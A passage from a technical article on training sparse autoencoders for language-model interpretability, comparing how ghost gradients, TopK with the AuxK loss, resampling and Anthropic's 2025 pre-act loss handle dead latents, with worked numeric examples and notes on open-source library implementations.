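The oversized starting reconstruction is one possible cause. Anthropic has not published the number of dimensions in Claude 3 Sonnet or the starting length of the decoder vectors. But even with 8,192 dimensions and a length of 0.05, the bottom of the suggested range, 34 million latents would start with a reconstruction about five times too long. With 4 million latents, the reconstruction would be too short under the same assumptions, so an oversized reconstruction would not explain the 35%.

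Another possible cause is a shortage of data. Templeton and colleagues chose the number of training steps for the largest SAE by estimating what would give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. As compute increased, the estimated best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps, which leaves fewer tokens per latent in wider SAEs. But they also reasoned that if an SAE needs a certain number of examples of a concept to learn it, the data should grow in proportion to the number of latents. Training chosen to minimize loss for a given amount of compute may therefore end before many latents have learned a concept, although more training would help only those that still fire.

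Whatever the cause, Anthropic's April reason for using no remedy did not hold at this width, where 65% of the SAE's latents were dead. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader's response to the paper, noted that the SAEs used no special trick such as ghost gradients. By Anthropic's January argument, ghost gradients should be worth their extra compute on an SAE with so many dead latents. They might not have worked, given the weak results on larger models in February, but Anthropic reported no test of either method on an SAE this wide. Instead, it kept changing the training recipe, and in January 2025 it described a new version in the Transformer Circuits Thread. This version sets the encoder biases so that latents start out firing at a chosen rate, which the team thought was important for avoiding dead latents.

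## TopK autoencoders and the AuxK loss

In May 2024, Anthropic reported that 65% of the latents in its largest SAE were dead. A month later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported that only 7% were dead in a 16-million-latent SAE trained on GPT-4. Both teams counted a latent as dead if it did not activate over 10 million tokens. OpenAI's SAE had about 15 million live latents and Anthropic's had about 12 million, although Anthropic's was twice as wide. The language models and training budgets also differed, so the training recipe may not explain the whole gap.

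OpenAI replaced the L1 penalty with an activation rule called TopK. It also kept an explicit remedy for dead latents, whereas Anthropic had stopped using one in April. The remedy is an extra loss called AuxK, which resembles ghost gradients but is simpler and needs less compute.

### The TopK rule

On each input, TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the others to zero. If k is 2 and five latents have pre-activations of 6, 3.5, 2, 1 and −1, their activations are 6, 3.5, 0, 0 and 0. Gao and colleagues took the rule from a 2013 paper by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey. The rest of the SAE stays almost the same, and the loss is just the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

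The 2023 design needed the L1 penalty to keep most latents off. A TopK autoencoder doesn't need the penalty because at most k latents can fire. Researchers can also set L0 directly instead of searching for the λ that produces the L0 they want, which makes it easier to compare SAEs at the same sparsity.

Dropping the penalty also stops it from shrinking activations. Suppose that a single latent fires on an input x. The activation that minimizes ‖x − fd‖² + λf is

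f = x·d − λ/2

With x·d = 3 and λ = 1, the best activation under the penalty is 2.5, but an activation of 3 gives the best reconstruction. Gao and colleagues tested for this shrinkage in trained SAEs. They fixed which latents were active on each input and searched for the activation values that minimized the error. In ReLU SAEs, these values were larger on average than the original activations, as expected from shrinkage. In TopK SAEs, the corrections were smaller and had no consistent direction. The corrected ReLU SAEs still reconstructed worse than the TopK ones, so shrinkage was only part of their disadvantage.

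On GPT-2 small, TopK SAEs had lower reconstruction error than ReLU SAEs at the same L0, and the gap grew with width. With 32,768 latents, they performed about as well as Google DeepMind's Gated SAEs. These results don't show that TopK keeps latents alive.

### Why latents still die

For a latent that TopK keeps, the effect of raising its activation is

gᵢ = −2 r·dᵢ

This is the earlier formula without λ, so training raises the activation whenever the residual and the decoder vector have any positive overlap. Latents still die in TopK autoencoders, so the penalty is not the only cause.

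But a latent outside the top k still gets no gradient, just like one that a ReLU has set to zero. In the example above, the latents with pre-activations of 2 and 1 would both fire in a ReLU SAE, but in the TopK SAE neither gets a gradient from this input. If a latent never ranks among the k largest, its weights never change.

Such a latent may be inactive without ever having a negative pre-activation. In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors wrote that the (k+1)th largest value is almost always substantially positive. OpenAI's code applies a ReLU after TopK as a precaution, but Gao and colleagues found it made no visible difference to training.

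Because only the ranking matters, a latent can die even if its own weights stay the same. The latents in the top k get trained, and if training raises their pre-activations, the cutoff rises for all the others. The cutoff can also fall and revive dead latents, which cannot happen in a ReLU SAE. A shift in the shared bias b can revive them too, as it could in the 2023 design, but in both cases the revival happens by chance.

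One of OpenAI's experiments shows how unevenly TopK can select latents. An SAE with 2 million latents and k = 32, trained on batches of 131,072 tokens, allows about 4.2 million activations per step, or two per latent. Over ten million tokens, which is 76 steps, the average latent would fire about 150 times. A dead latent doesn't fire at all in that window, so when most latents die, a minority must account for nearly all the activations.

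### AuxK step by step

AuxK gives dead latents a separate task on which they compete only with one another. Each training step runs as follows.

1. Run the SAE normally and compute the residual r = x − x̂.
2. Flag every latent that has not fired in the last 10 million tokens as dead.
3. On each input, select the flagged latents with the largest pre-activations. Gao and colleagues typically select 512 and call this number k_aux.
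4. Add up what these latents would write, r̂ = Σ zᵢdᵢ, where zᵢ is the latent's pre-activation, or zero if that is negative.
5. Compute the auxiliary loss ‖r − r̂‖², normalized separately for each token.
6. Multiply it by a small weight, typically 1/32, and add it to the reconstruction loss.

Gao and colleagues normalize the auxiliary loss separately for each token because the size of the residual changes during training. Dividing by the residual's squared length, for instance, gives a loss of 1 when the selected latents contribute nothing and 0 when they reproduce the residual perfectly. They set k_aux to a power of two close to half the dimension of the language model's activations, and found that training was not very sensitive to k_aux or to the auxiliary loss's weight. At very large scale the auxiliary loss occasionally became NaN, and the code then set it to zero to keep it from ruining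 the run.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) computes the auxiliary loss with the 256 dead latents that have the largest pre-activations, or with all dead latents if there are fewer than 256. It treats the residual left by the live latents as a constant when computing gradients, so the auxiliary loss does not train the live latents to change that residual. The loss directly changes only the selected latents' weights and the shared bias, but a change in the bias can later affect every latent's pre-activation.

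The five latents from the TopK example show how this works. Let the live ones have the pre-activations 6 and 3.5, and let the residual be (3, 4). The other three are dead:

- latent A has a pre-activation of 2 and the decoder vector (1, 0)
- latent B has a pre-activation of 1 and the decoder vector (0, 1)
- latent C has a pre-activation of −1 and the decoder vector (0.6, 0.8)

If k_aux is 2, AuxK selects A and B. Their combined output is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (2, 1), which leaves (1, 3) of the residual unexplained. The squared error is 1 + 9 = 10. Dividing by the residual's squared length, 25, gives 0.4, and multiplying by the weight of 1/32 gives 0.0125.

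Before normalization and weighting, the gradient on each selected pre-activation is −2 dᵢ·(r − r̂), which is −2 for A and −6 for B, so both pre-activations rise. If training repeated this input and the decoder vectors stayed fixed, A would settle at 3 and B at 4, where they fully reconstruct the residual. Once B passed 3.5, it would replace the weaker live latent in the top two, count as alive and train on the ordinary loss. A, at 3, would still not fire on this input.

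AuxK thus pushes a dead latent's pre-activation toward the size of the error it could fix, however high the cutoff for the top k is. The latent revives if that size exceeds the smallest activation that TopK currently keeps. This is a sensible test, because a latent that could contribute only 3 has a weak claim to the place of one that contributes 3.5. (In practice the decoder vectors also turn toward the unexplained part of the residual, so A could end up contributing more than this.)

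Latent C gets no gradient, even though its decoder vector points exactly along the residual. AuxK selects latents by pre-activation, so it can skip the most useful one. Raising k_aux to 3 would not give C a gradient either, because the ReLU in step 4 turns its pre-activation of −1 into zero.

### Comparison with ghost gradients

Gao and colleagues describe AuxK as similar to ghost gradients. Both methods train dead latents to reproduce the residual, but they differ in almost every other detail.

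| | Ghost gradients | AuxK |
|---|---|---|
| Time without firing before a latent counts as dead | 2 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
| Dead latents trained on each input | All | Typically the 512 with the largest pre-activations |
| Activation function | Exponential | ReLU |
| Length of the dead latents' output | Rescaled to half the residual's length | Not rescaled |
| Size of the extra loss | Equal to the reconstruction loss | Normalized for each token, then weighted by 1/32 |
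| Extra compute | Roughly double, by Anthropic's estimate | About 10% |

The exponential used in ghost gradients is less necessary with TopK, because many silent latents already have positive pre-activations. Applying it to these latents could also produce enormous activations.

On the example above, the two methods give these gradients on the three dead latents' pre-activations, before any normalization or weighting of the loss:

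| Dead latent | Ghost gradients | AuxK |
|---|---|---|
| A (pre-activation 2) | −3.0 | −2 |
| B (pre-activation 1) | −5.1 | −6 |
| C (pre-activation −1) | −0.6 | 0 |

Ghost gradients reach C, though weakly. AuxK works less well than ghost gradients for latents far below zero. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence (2026)* therefore replaces the ReLU in the auxiliary pass with a leaky ReLU, which lets reduced negative values through. Simon and colleagues link AuxK's failure on some language models to latents that stay below zero.

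AuxK does not rescale the latent's output, so the 60-degree condition on ghost gradients does not apply. For a single dead latent with a positive pre-activation a, the gradient of the AuxK loss with respect to a is −2(r·d − a), where r is the residual and d is the unit decoder vector. Training therefore raises a whenever r·d is greater than a. For example, a residual of length 5 at 80 degrees to d has a component of about 0.87 along d, so AuxK raises a pre-activation of 0.5. Ghost gradients would lower it, because they first scale the latent's output to 2.5.

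The AuxK loss also avoids the flaw that Rajamanoharan found in ghost gradients, where each dead latent's gradient grows as the others revive. The other dead latents affect a latent's AuxK gradient only through the part of the residual they already explain. The gradient should therefore stay at roughly the same scale whether a hundred latents are dead or ten thousand, with no correction for the fraction dead.

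The weight of 1/32 probably matters less than it seems to, because Adam largely cancels its effect on dead latents, just as it largely cancels the effect of the ghost loss's size. A small weight should still reduce the two side effects that may have hurt the original ghost gradients: the pull on the shared bias and the slow learning of newly revived latents.

Adam stops cancelling the scale of the gradients when they are so small that epsilon, a constant in the denominator of its update, outweighs them. Gao and colleagues ran into this problem because averaging over a large batch shrinks the gradients, and they reduced epsilon to 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰. The problem should be worse for dead latents, because their only gradient comes from the AuxK loss, which is multiplied by 1/32. AuxK could therefore be much less effective with epsilon at its usual value of 10⁻⁸.

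AuxK adds little compute because it reuses the pre-activations that the encoder already calculates for every latent to find the top k, a step that takes most of the training compute. It then decodes only 512 latents. OpenAI also wrote code that skips multiplications by zero, which in theory makes training up to six times more efficient. With ghost gradients, most of that saving would disappear when many latents are dead, because the exponential is never zero and the decoder would have to process every dead latent on every input.

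AuxK selects at most 512 dead latents for each input, but the selection changes from input to input. If 90% of 2 million latents were dead, each would still be selected about 35 times per step on average in a batch of 131,072 tokens. As with the ordinary top k, the selections may be uneven, and a dead latent that never ranks among the top 512 dead ones gets no gradient from AuxK.

### What the tests found

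Gao and colleagues tested their remedies on autoencoders with 2 million latents and k = 32, trained on GPT-2 small. Without either remedy, up to 90% of the latents died. With AuxK, transposed initialization or both, the number of dead latents rose sharply early in training and then generally declined. They attribute the reduction in dead latents mostly to the combination of the two and do not say which contributed more.

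With transposed initialization alone, the share of dead latents declined even though no loss was acting on them. Some must have revived because the cutoff dropped for some inputs or because the shared bias moved. A death rate measured early in training can therefore be higher than the final one. OpenAI lacked the resources to train its 16-million-latent SAE to convergence, so its 7% death rate might have fallen further.

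In a separate test with 131,072 latents, transposed initialization substantially lowered the reconstruction error, probably because it makes the top k a useful selection from the start. When each latent's encoder and decoder vectors are parallel, the latents that rank highest are those whose decoder vectors align best with the input, whereas with unrelated vectors the top latents write in arbitrary directions. This may also be why the initialization works well with AuxK, which selects dead latents by pre-activation too. The dead latents it picks already point toward the input, so they are more likely to match the part that the SAE missed.

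OpenAI also scaled the encoder vectors so that the initial reconstructions had the same length as the inputs. This had no effect with transposed initialization and was slightly harmful without it. This is weak evidence about the oversized initial reconstructions in Anthropic's April recipe, because only k latents contribute to each reconstruction in a TopK SAE, so the initial length depends much less on width.

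Two later studies show the effect of AuxK more clearly because they removed it and kept transposed initialization. *Explanations that Transfer* trained TopK SAEs with 9,216 latents on embeddings of medical texts, where each embedding is a single vector that summarizes a whole passage or query. AuxK cut the number of dead latents from 2,713 (29%) to 38 (0.4%) with k = 64, and from 1,296 (14%) to 184 (2%) with k = 128.

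*Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. Its main SAE on Qwen3-8B had 65,536 latents and no dead ones. Without AuxK, between 61% and 83% of the latents died on Qwen3-8B and between 54% and 69% on Gemma-2-2B, so transposed initialization was not enough on these two models. It may also be insufficient on GPT-2 small at larger widths, but we can't tell from Gao and colleagues' conclusion about the combination.

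A low death rate would mean little if the revived latents were as useless as those in the ultralow density cluster. Gao and colleagues looked for a second peak in their histograms of feature density and found none; the logarithm of the density roughly followed a single bell curve. They counted firings over 15 million tokens, so a latent with a density of one in 100,000 would fire about 150 times. A large cluster at that density, roughly where Nanda's cluster was, would have been easy to see. Anthropic's cluster was at about one in 10 million, where a latent would fire only once or twice in the sample, so the histograms are weaker evidence against a cluster like that.

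Latents can be wasteful without being dead. Naihin and Stambler compared their standard SAE with one whose encoder mostly ignores the input vector's length. Neither had dead latents, but the standard SAE's latents with no counterpart in the other SAE fired 22 times more often on the longest quarter of input vectors than on the shortest quarter. This suggests that many of them tracked length rather than a concept. When the single best latent was used to detect each of several labeled concepts, accuracy averaged 67% for the standard SAE and 81% for the other.

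### How much credit TopK deserves

The 90% figure comes from a TopK SAE, so the activation rule did not prevent dead latents by itself. OpenAI's comparisons with other designs suggest the same conclusion. Its baselines on GPT-2 small included ReLU and Gated SAEs, both with an L1 penalty. Gao and colleagues resampled the dead latents in these baselines four times during training. The ReLU runs lasted about 390,000 steps, and the team tried resampling intervals of 12,500 and 25,000 steps.

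Instead of resampling, the GPT-4 baselines used two parts of the recipe that Anthropic published in the Transformer Circuits Thread in April: a gradual increase in the L1 coefficient and a penalty that accounts for decoder length.

On both models, the baselines generally had few dead latents, and no more than the TopK SAEs. Resampling, which had given erratic results on Gemma-7B, worked well here, and so did prevention alone. TopK's advantage over these baselines in reconstruction therefore can't come from having more live latents.

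Google DeepMind had a similar experience a month later. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) compared several SAE designs with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B. Gated SAEs needed resampling to train well with the original L1 penalty, but not with a penalty that, like Anthropic's, accounts for the length of the decoder vectors. This is the best evidence so far that Anthropic's change to the penalty helps keep latents alive, which Anthropic never tested separately. The team trained its TopK SAEs using AuxK, with k_aux set to 512.

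The baselines do not show that resampling or a gradual penalty would have worked as well as AuxK in OpenAI's largest SAE, which had 16 million latents. Gao and colleagues compared activation rules at stated widths of up to 131,072 latents, less than a hundredth of that size, and Anthropic's April recipe had left far more latents dead at greater widths. At 16 million latents, OpenAI published a death rate only for TopK with AuxK and transposed initialization.

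## What later papers and code mean by "ghost gradients"

Gao and colleagues compared AuxK to ghost gradients when they introduced it, and at least one later paper uses "ghost gradients" for what is essentially AuxK. Some public code has also used the name for faulty versions of the original method. "Used ghost gradients" can therefore mean several things in a researcher's report, including using a loss that gives dead latents no gradient at all.

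### AuxK under the name "Ghost Grad"

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested whether SAEs can separate the meanings of ambiguous words. Their benchmark has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space". The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs, and different meanings in the other half. For each sentence, the team finds the latent that fires most strongly on the word. An SAE does well if the two sentences share this latent exactly when the word means the same thing in both.

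Minegishi and colleagues trained their SAEs with an extra loss that the main text calls "Ghost Grads", citing Jermyn and Templeton's January 2024 note. The appendix describes a loss much closer to AuxK. It applies to latents that have not fired for 10 million tokens, trains 512 of them to reproduce the residual, has a weight of 1/32 and adds about 10% to the compute. Gao and colleagues had published the same four figures for AuxK in 2024. The appendix omits the exponential and the two rescaling steps that distinguish ghost gradients. Minegishi and colleagues call their loss a modified version of ghost gradients, but when describing it they cite Gao and colleagues only for how to count dead latents.

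They tested the loss on the fourth layer of GPT-2 small, using a ReLU SAE with 24,576 latents and an L1 penalty. The number of dead latents rose substantially during training without the loss, but not with it. The SAE trained with the loss also had better accuracy, precision and recall on the benchmark.

AuxK and ghost gradients both train dead latents on the residual, and this result is evidence that doing so helps. It doesn't show whether the parts unique to ghost gradients help. The team also compared the loss only with using no remedy, so the result is not evidence for or against Anthropic's claim that ghost gradients beat resampling.

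The result is puzzling even as evidence about AuxK. OpenAI designed AuxK for TopK SAEs, in which a silent latent often has a positive pre-activation. In a ReLU SAE, a dead latent never has one, so AuxK's ReLU blocks its gradient. An exact copy of AuxK would therefore revive almost nothing in the SAE that Minegishi and colleagues tested. Since the loss did keep latents alive, their code probably lets negative pre-activations through or differs from the appendix in some other way. According to the appendix, the loss also selects the dead latents "with the least activation", whereas AuxK selects those with the largest pre-activations. Anyone building on the result would need to check the team's public code, because the name and the formula may not match what was run.

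The size of the effect may differ in other SAEs. By default, the team trained on sentences from the dataset behind its benchmark, for 200,000 steps of 8,192 activation vectors each. That is 1.6 billion vectors, so training must have repeated the same sentences many times, and Bricken and colleagues had linked repeated data to more dead latents. The benchmark also counts only the strongest latent on each word, so it barely tests most of the revived latents.

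### Anthropic's correction notices

Minegishi and colleagues cited the January note without mentioning that Anthropic had reported, about ten months earlier, that ghost gradients no longer improved its training.

The change is easy to miss. Anthropic added the line "Our views on ghost grads have changed" under the title of the January note, with a reference to the March 2024 update but no details. The text below still describes ghost gradients as working significantly better than resampling. Anthropic put the same notice above the follow-up on ghost gradients in its February post, and a separate notice about Adam's beta1 setting and pruning above the list of other training improvements.

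The note is titled "Ghost Grads: An improvement on resampling", so anyone who lists it in a bibliography repeats the January claim without the notice. A reader who follows only that citation may also miss the February follow-up, in which Anthropic limited its claim of a big improvement to one-layer models.

Citing Anthropic's January note without its March update doesn't invalidate an experiment, because the update concerned only Anthropic's own training process. But the January note isn't evidence that Anthropic currently recommends the method, and researchers who adopt it need evidence from their own setup.

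### Subtracting the bias twice

Code that follows the January note can still train dead latents toward the wrong target. *A note on ghost grads* reports that at least two independent implementations added the decoder bias b to the dead latents' output before comparing it with the residual. This mistake is easy to make because an SAE's code usually has one function that multiplies the activations by D and adds b, and a programmer who reuses this function for the ghost output adds b too.

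The dead latents' output u should match the residual x − x̂ by itself. With the mistake, training instead aims for u + b ≈ x − x̂. Since x̂ = Df + b, and leaving the scale factor aside, the target becomes

u ≈ x − x̂ − b = x − Df − 2b

The bias b is subtracted twice, so the dead latents learn partly to cancel it. The mistake is harmless if b is close to zero, but in the 2023 design b starts at the geometric median of the data, which can be far from zero.

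The mistake can also disable the scaling step. In the published method, a large scale factor s makes up for the tiny exponential of a latent far below zero. If the code adds b before scaling, the combined output is never tiny, so s stays small and the latent's gradient can become too small even for Adam to compensate.

The table shows the effect of several versions of ghost gradients on the dead latent from the earlier worked example, with the decoder vector (1, 0) and the residual (3, 4). It gives the gradient on the pre-activation, before any weighting of the extra loss, for a pre-activation just below zero and for one far below. A negative gradient means that the pre-activation rises. In the second row, b is (0, 5).

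| Version | Pre-activation −2 | Pre-activation −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost gradients as published | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| With b added before scaling | −0.40 | −0.000000006 |
| With the exponential after the ReLU | 0 | 0 |
| AuxK | 0 | 0 |
| AuxK without its ReLU | −10 | −46 |

The third row is Bloom's first version. The last row is one possible reading of the loss that Minegishi and colleagues used. It pushes a latent harder the further the latent is below zero, but with a different decoder vector it can push the latent further from firing. The exponential in ghost gradients avoids this problem.

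To detect these differences, one can check whether the encoder vector of a latent the code has flagged as dead receives a gradient, then compare the target with the plain residual, which should reveal an extra b. The method's name and the value of the rescaled ghost loss don't reveal the differences.

### The option in open-source libraries

Two open-source libraries for training SAEs offered ghost gradients as an option. An outside contributor added them to dictionary_learning, which Marks and Mueller had released in 2023. This probably happened in early 2024, since a commenter on Bloom's February post quoted code from the library that already supported them.

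In a later README for their *dictionary_learning* library, Marks and Mueller list ghost gradients as one of three experimental features and warn that these will probably be deprecated in future releases. They describe what happened when they tried the other two, but give no result for ghost gradients. Resampling, by contrast, is one of the library's ordinary training options. The README also covers OpenAI's TopK SAEs, so ghost gradients were still a documented feature after June 2024.

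Bloom wrote the training code *MATS SAE Training* and, in its README, advised users always to switch ghost gradients on and leave resampling off. Under the example settings, a latent counts as dead after 5,000 steps of 4,096 tokens without firing. That is about 20 million tokens, ten times Anthropic's window, so a dead latent gets no help until much later than Jermyn and Templeton intended.

The version of the code also matters. Bloom's first SAEs used the misplaced exponential. After Bloom got the option working, the project's history shows at least two more fixes to it, including one to the squared error in the ghost loss. Bloom corrected only part of *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, which still describes the share of dead latents as "just way lower than you'd be able to get without ghost gradients". Researchers can also find these SAEs on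 Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, and may use them without seeing the corrections.

Bloom's code later became SAELens, a library for training SAEs and loading pretrained ones. In April 2025 a contributor, chanind (2025), proposed in *Refactor arch configs* to delete ghost gradients and several other options described as "legacy / not well used or documented". The removal went into version 6. SAELens' *Releases* (2025) lists version 6.14 in October, so version 6 came out between April and October.

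In the migration guide for version 6, the SAELens maintainers explained that the number of options had become confusing for new users and that best practices for training had changed rapidly. They did not claim that ghost gradients fail, but they were much more definite about another deleted option. The maintainers now always multiply the L1 penalty by decoder length, which they describe in the guide as "always the right thing to do", and chanind considered any other choice almost always wrong. The removal of ghost gradients is therefore evidence that few people used the option, but it does not test whether the method works.

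The replacement for ReLU SAEs looks much like Anthropic's April 2024 recipe. Version 6 of SAELens always uses Anthropic's initialization from that month, and the example in its guide uses the recipe's default L1 coefficient of 5 and learning rate of 0.00005. Unlike the recipe, the example still subtracts the shared bias from the input.

The configuration files of SAEs trained with earlier versions still contain the old option, as a setting called use_ghost_grads. A value of true means the option was on during training. The setting doesn't identify the version of the code, so it doesn't show whether an SAE was trained with Bloom's misplaced exponential or after the fix.

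## How autoencoders trained since 2025 handle dead latents

SAELens dropped ghost gradients in 2025, but researchers still take steps to keep latents alive when training SAEs. These steps are now usually part of the standard loss or the starting weights, so a paper may cover them in a single line. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, adopts "the two standard mitigations" that Gao and colleagues introduced, presumably AuxK and transposed initialization.

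Resampling is also still in use. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) gives pseudocode for a TopK SAE with resampling, and *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) uses resampling in an SAE trained on a model of clinical records. The clinical SAE has 3,072 latents, and its training code checks every 500 steps for latents to resample, fifty times as often as Bricken and colleagues did.

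### Anthropic's loss on silent latents

In January 2025, Anthropic published a new recipe for JumpReLU SAEs, a design from Google DeepMind. A JumpReLU keeps a pre-activation only if it exceeds a threshold, which training sets separately for each latent. The recipe adds this term to the loss:

P = λ_P Σᵢ ReLU(θᵢ − zᵢ) ‖dᵢ‖

Here θᵢ is the latent's threshold, zᵢ its pre-activation and ‖dᵢ‖ the length of its decoder vector. The coefficient λ_P is 0.000003. Anthropic calls this term the pre-act loss.

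Anthropic's own formula uses the latent's activation instead of zᵢ. A silent latent's activation is always zero, so that version would give its encoder vector no gradient. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) follows the recipe but uses the pre-activation in the loss, which is almost certainly what Anthropic meant.

On every input where a latent is below its threshold, the gradient on its pre-activation is −λ_P‖dᵢ‖. Gradient descent therefore always pushes the pre-activation up, as strongly at −20 as at −2. The gradient on the encoder vector is this value times the input. For a latent that never fires, these gradients average to a multiple of the mean input, so training turns the encoder vector toward the mean input and raises the latent's bias.

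The coefficient is tiny because most latents are inactive on almost every input, and the pushes add up. For a latent with a decoder vector of length one, the pushes between two firings total 0.003 if it fires once in 1,000 tokens and 3 if it fires once in a million. The loss therefore mainly affects rare and dead latents.

Adam largely cancels the effect of the small coefficient on a dead latent, as it does for AuxK's weight. Suppose the inputs have 512 entries, each with a mean of 0.1 or −0.1. At Anthropic's default learning rate of 0.0002, updates to the encoder vector raise the average pre-activation by about 0.01 per step, while updates to the bias add only 0.0002. A latent whose average pre-activation starts 1 below its threshold would reach the threshold in about 100 steps.

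If the code follows the formula exactly, the loss also shortens the decoder vectors of silent latents, because a shorter vector makes P smaller. A revived latent may then contribute little to the reconstruction at first.

| | Ghost gradients | Anthropic's 2025 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Latents affected | Those silent for 2 million tokens | Any latent, on each input where it is silent |
| Effect on the pre-activation | Up or down, depending on the residual | Always up |
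| Effect on the decoder vector | Turns it toward the residual | Only shortens it |
| Size of the extra loss | Equal to the reconstruction loss | Weighted by 0.000003 |
| Second pass through the decoder | Yes | No |

Ghost gradients train a dead latent on the SAE's residual, but Anthropic's 2025 loss doesn't depend on the residual. The dead latent in the ghost gradients example has the decoder vector (1, 0). If the residual is (0, 5), the latent can't reduce the error by firing along this vector, so ghost gradients lower its pre-activation while turning the vector. Anthropic's loss raises the pre-activation anyway. Latents can therefore start firing before they are useful, and they have to learn a useful direction before the sparsity penalty turns them off again.

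The new penalty should give them more time to do so, because its coefficient rises from zero over the entire run rather than over the first 5%, as in the April 2024 recipe. The penalty also levels off as activations grow, so it puts little pressure on a latent that fires strongly.

Anthropic's loss works without a detection window, so it also acts on the almost-dead latents that resampling missed. It gives a gradient even to latents whose pre-activations are negative on every input. Simon and colleagues found that AuxK does not help revive these latents.

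### Biases that make every latent fire

The recipe also prevents latents from starting out dead. Anthropic runs a sample of the data through the untrained encoder and sets each latent's bias so that it fires on a fraction 10,000/m of inputs, where m is the number of latents. About 10,000 latents then fire on each input, however many latents there are. Each latent fires on 7.6% of inputs in an autoencoder with 131,072 latents, and on 1% in an autoencoder with 1 million.

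This step is essential because the encoder weights start small. Each encoder vector starts parallel to its decoder vector but scaled by n/m, where n is the input dimension and m is the number of latents. With 512 dimensions and 131,072 latents, typical pre-activations before adding the bias are about 0.002, while the thresholds start at about 1.1. With zero biases, no latent would fire on any input, so Anthropic's method sets the biases to about 1.10, just below the threshold.

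Starting close to the threshold also lets a silent latent get a gradient from the reconstruction loss. A JumpReLU's output jumps at its threshold, so training uses an artificial gradient, called a straight-through estimator, for inputs near the jump. With Anthropic's settings, this covers pre-activations within 1 of the threshold, which at the start of training includes nearly every latent on nearly every input. In a March 2025 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic confirmed that inactive latents get these gradients but thought they might not be important.

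Anthropic called the pre-act loss "extremely helpful in reducing dead features" and thought the bias initialization was also important. It published no death rates for either and said it had not extensively ablated its choices.

Outside reports on Anthropic's recipe are positive but mostly concern aspects other than dead latents. The post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* describes Anthropic's JumpReLU SAEs as easy to train, whereas Google DeepMind's version had needed about 2 billion tokens. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that on artificial data, a wide range of sparsity coefficients led to an L0 near the true number of active directions. Not everyone uses the whole recipe; Stevens, for example, quotes Anthropic's remark about the biases but uses Kaiming initialization, a standard way to choose random starting weights.

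Google DeepMind also relies on initialization and early training to keep latents alive. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released JumpReLU SAEs for models with up to 27 billion parameters. They used transposed initialization and zero biases, and raised the sparsity coefficient over the first 50,000 steps. Zero biases would silence every latent in Anthropic's recipe, but they don't here because the thresholds start at 0.001.

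### AuxK for nested and batch-wide selection

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adapted AuxK to BatchTopK SAEs, which select active latents across a whole batch rather than separately for each input. Their version uses up to half as many dead latents as the input has dimensions, or 384 for their 768-dimensional data.

They also multiply the auxiliary loss by the number of dead latents divided by 384, capped at 1. With 38 dead latents, the loss is about a tenth of its full strength. This resembles Rajamanoharan's correction to ghost gradients, though the correction is less necessary for AuxK.

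Matryoshka SAEs required a larger change. A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents and trains each of several nested groups to reconstruct the input on its own, which encourages the earliest latents to represent general concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used four groups, containing the first 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents.

Ordinary AuxK trains every dead latent on the residual of the full SAE. Suppose the input has a component of 5 units in the "animal" direction, which latent 3,000 represents perfectly but none of the first 128 latents do. The smallest group, which contains only those 128 latents, misses all 5 units. But the full SAE has no error in that direction, so AuxK does not train dead latents in the smallest group to represent it.

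Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore compute an auxiliary loss for each group m:

s_m ‖(x − x̂_m) − r̂_m‖²

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and r̂_m is the output of dead latents that belong to this group but not to a smaller one. The factor s_m is the number of these dead latents divided by 384, again capped at 1. The residual x − x̂_m counts as a constant. In the example, the dead latent can now learn "animal".

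This version produced fewer dead latents and better SAEs than ordinary AuxK, especially at low L0, but it did not eliminate dead latents.

### Dead latents at low L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied L0 from 15 to 45 and trained five SAEs at each setting. Their artificial data has 16,384 true directions, of which an average of 34 are active per input. At an L0 of 15, the number of dead latents rose in BatchTopK SAEs and rose more in Matryoshka SAEs, even though both used AuxK.

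Many of these latents were not dead but fired too rarely to be detected in the test on 1 million samples. Rare concepts can't explain this, as they might on real text, because even the rarest true direction is active about once in 2,000 samples, or 500 times during the test. A latent that fires less than once per million samples therefore misses nearly every occurrence of any direction it might represent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the SAEs are settling into poor local minima, solutions that small changes to the weights cannot improve.

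The limit on active latents may help explain why AuxK doesn't revive these dead ones. With 34 directions active but only 15 latents allowed to be, weaker activations are dropped even when they match real directions. AuxK also trains up to 384 dead latents to reconstruct the residual together, so each may learn to contribute too little to be among the 15 kept.

The same problem may also affect SAEs trained on a real model. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that making the sparsest SAEs wider did not measurably improve their reconstructions. One explanation it offers is that dead latents in these SAEs stayed dead during training, despite an auxiliary loss.

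Avoiding dead latents doesn't guarantee a good SAE, though. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested Matching Pursuit SAEs, which repeatedly select the latent whose decoder vector best matches the remaining error. These SAEs never had dead latents and gave the best reconstructions, but their latents matched the true directions poorly. The JumpReLU SAEs, trained with Google DeepMind's procedure, had few dead latents without Anthropic's extra loss.

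### One budget for 36 layers

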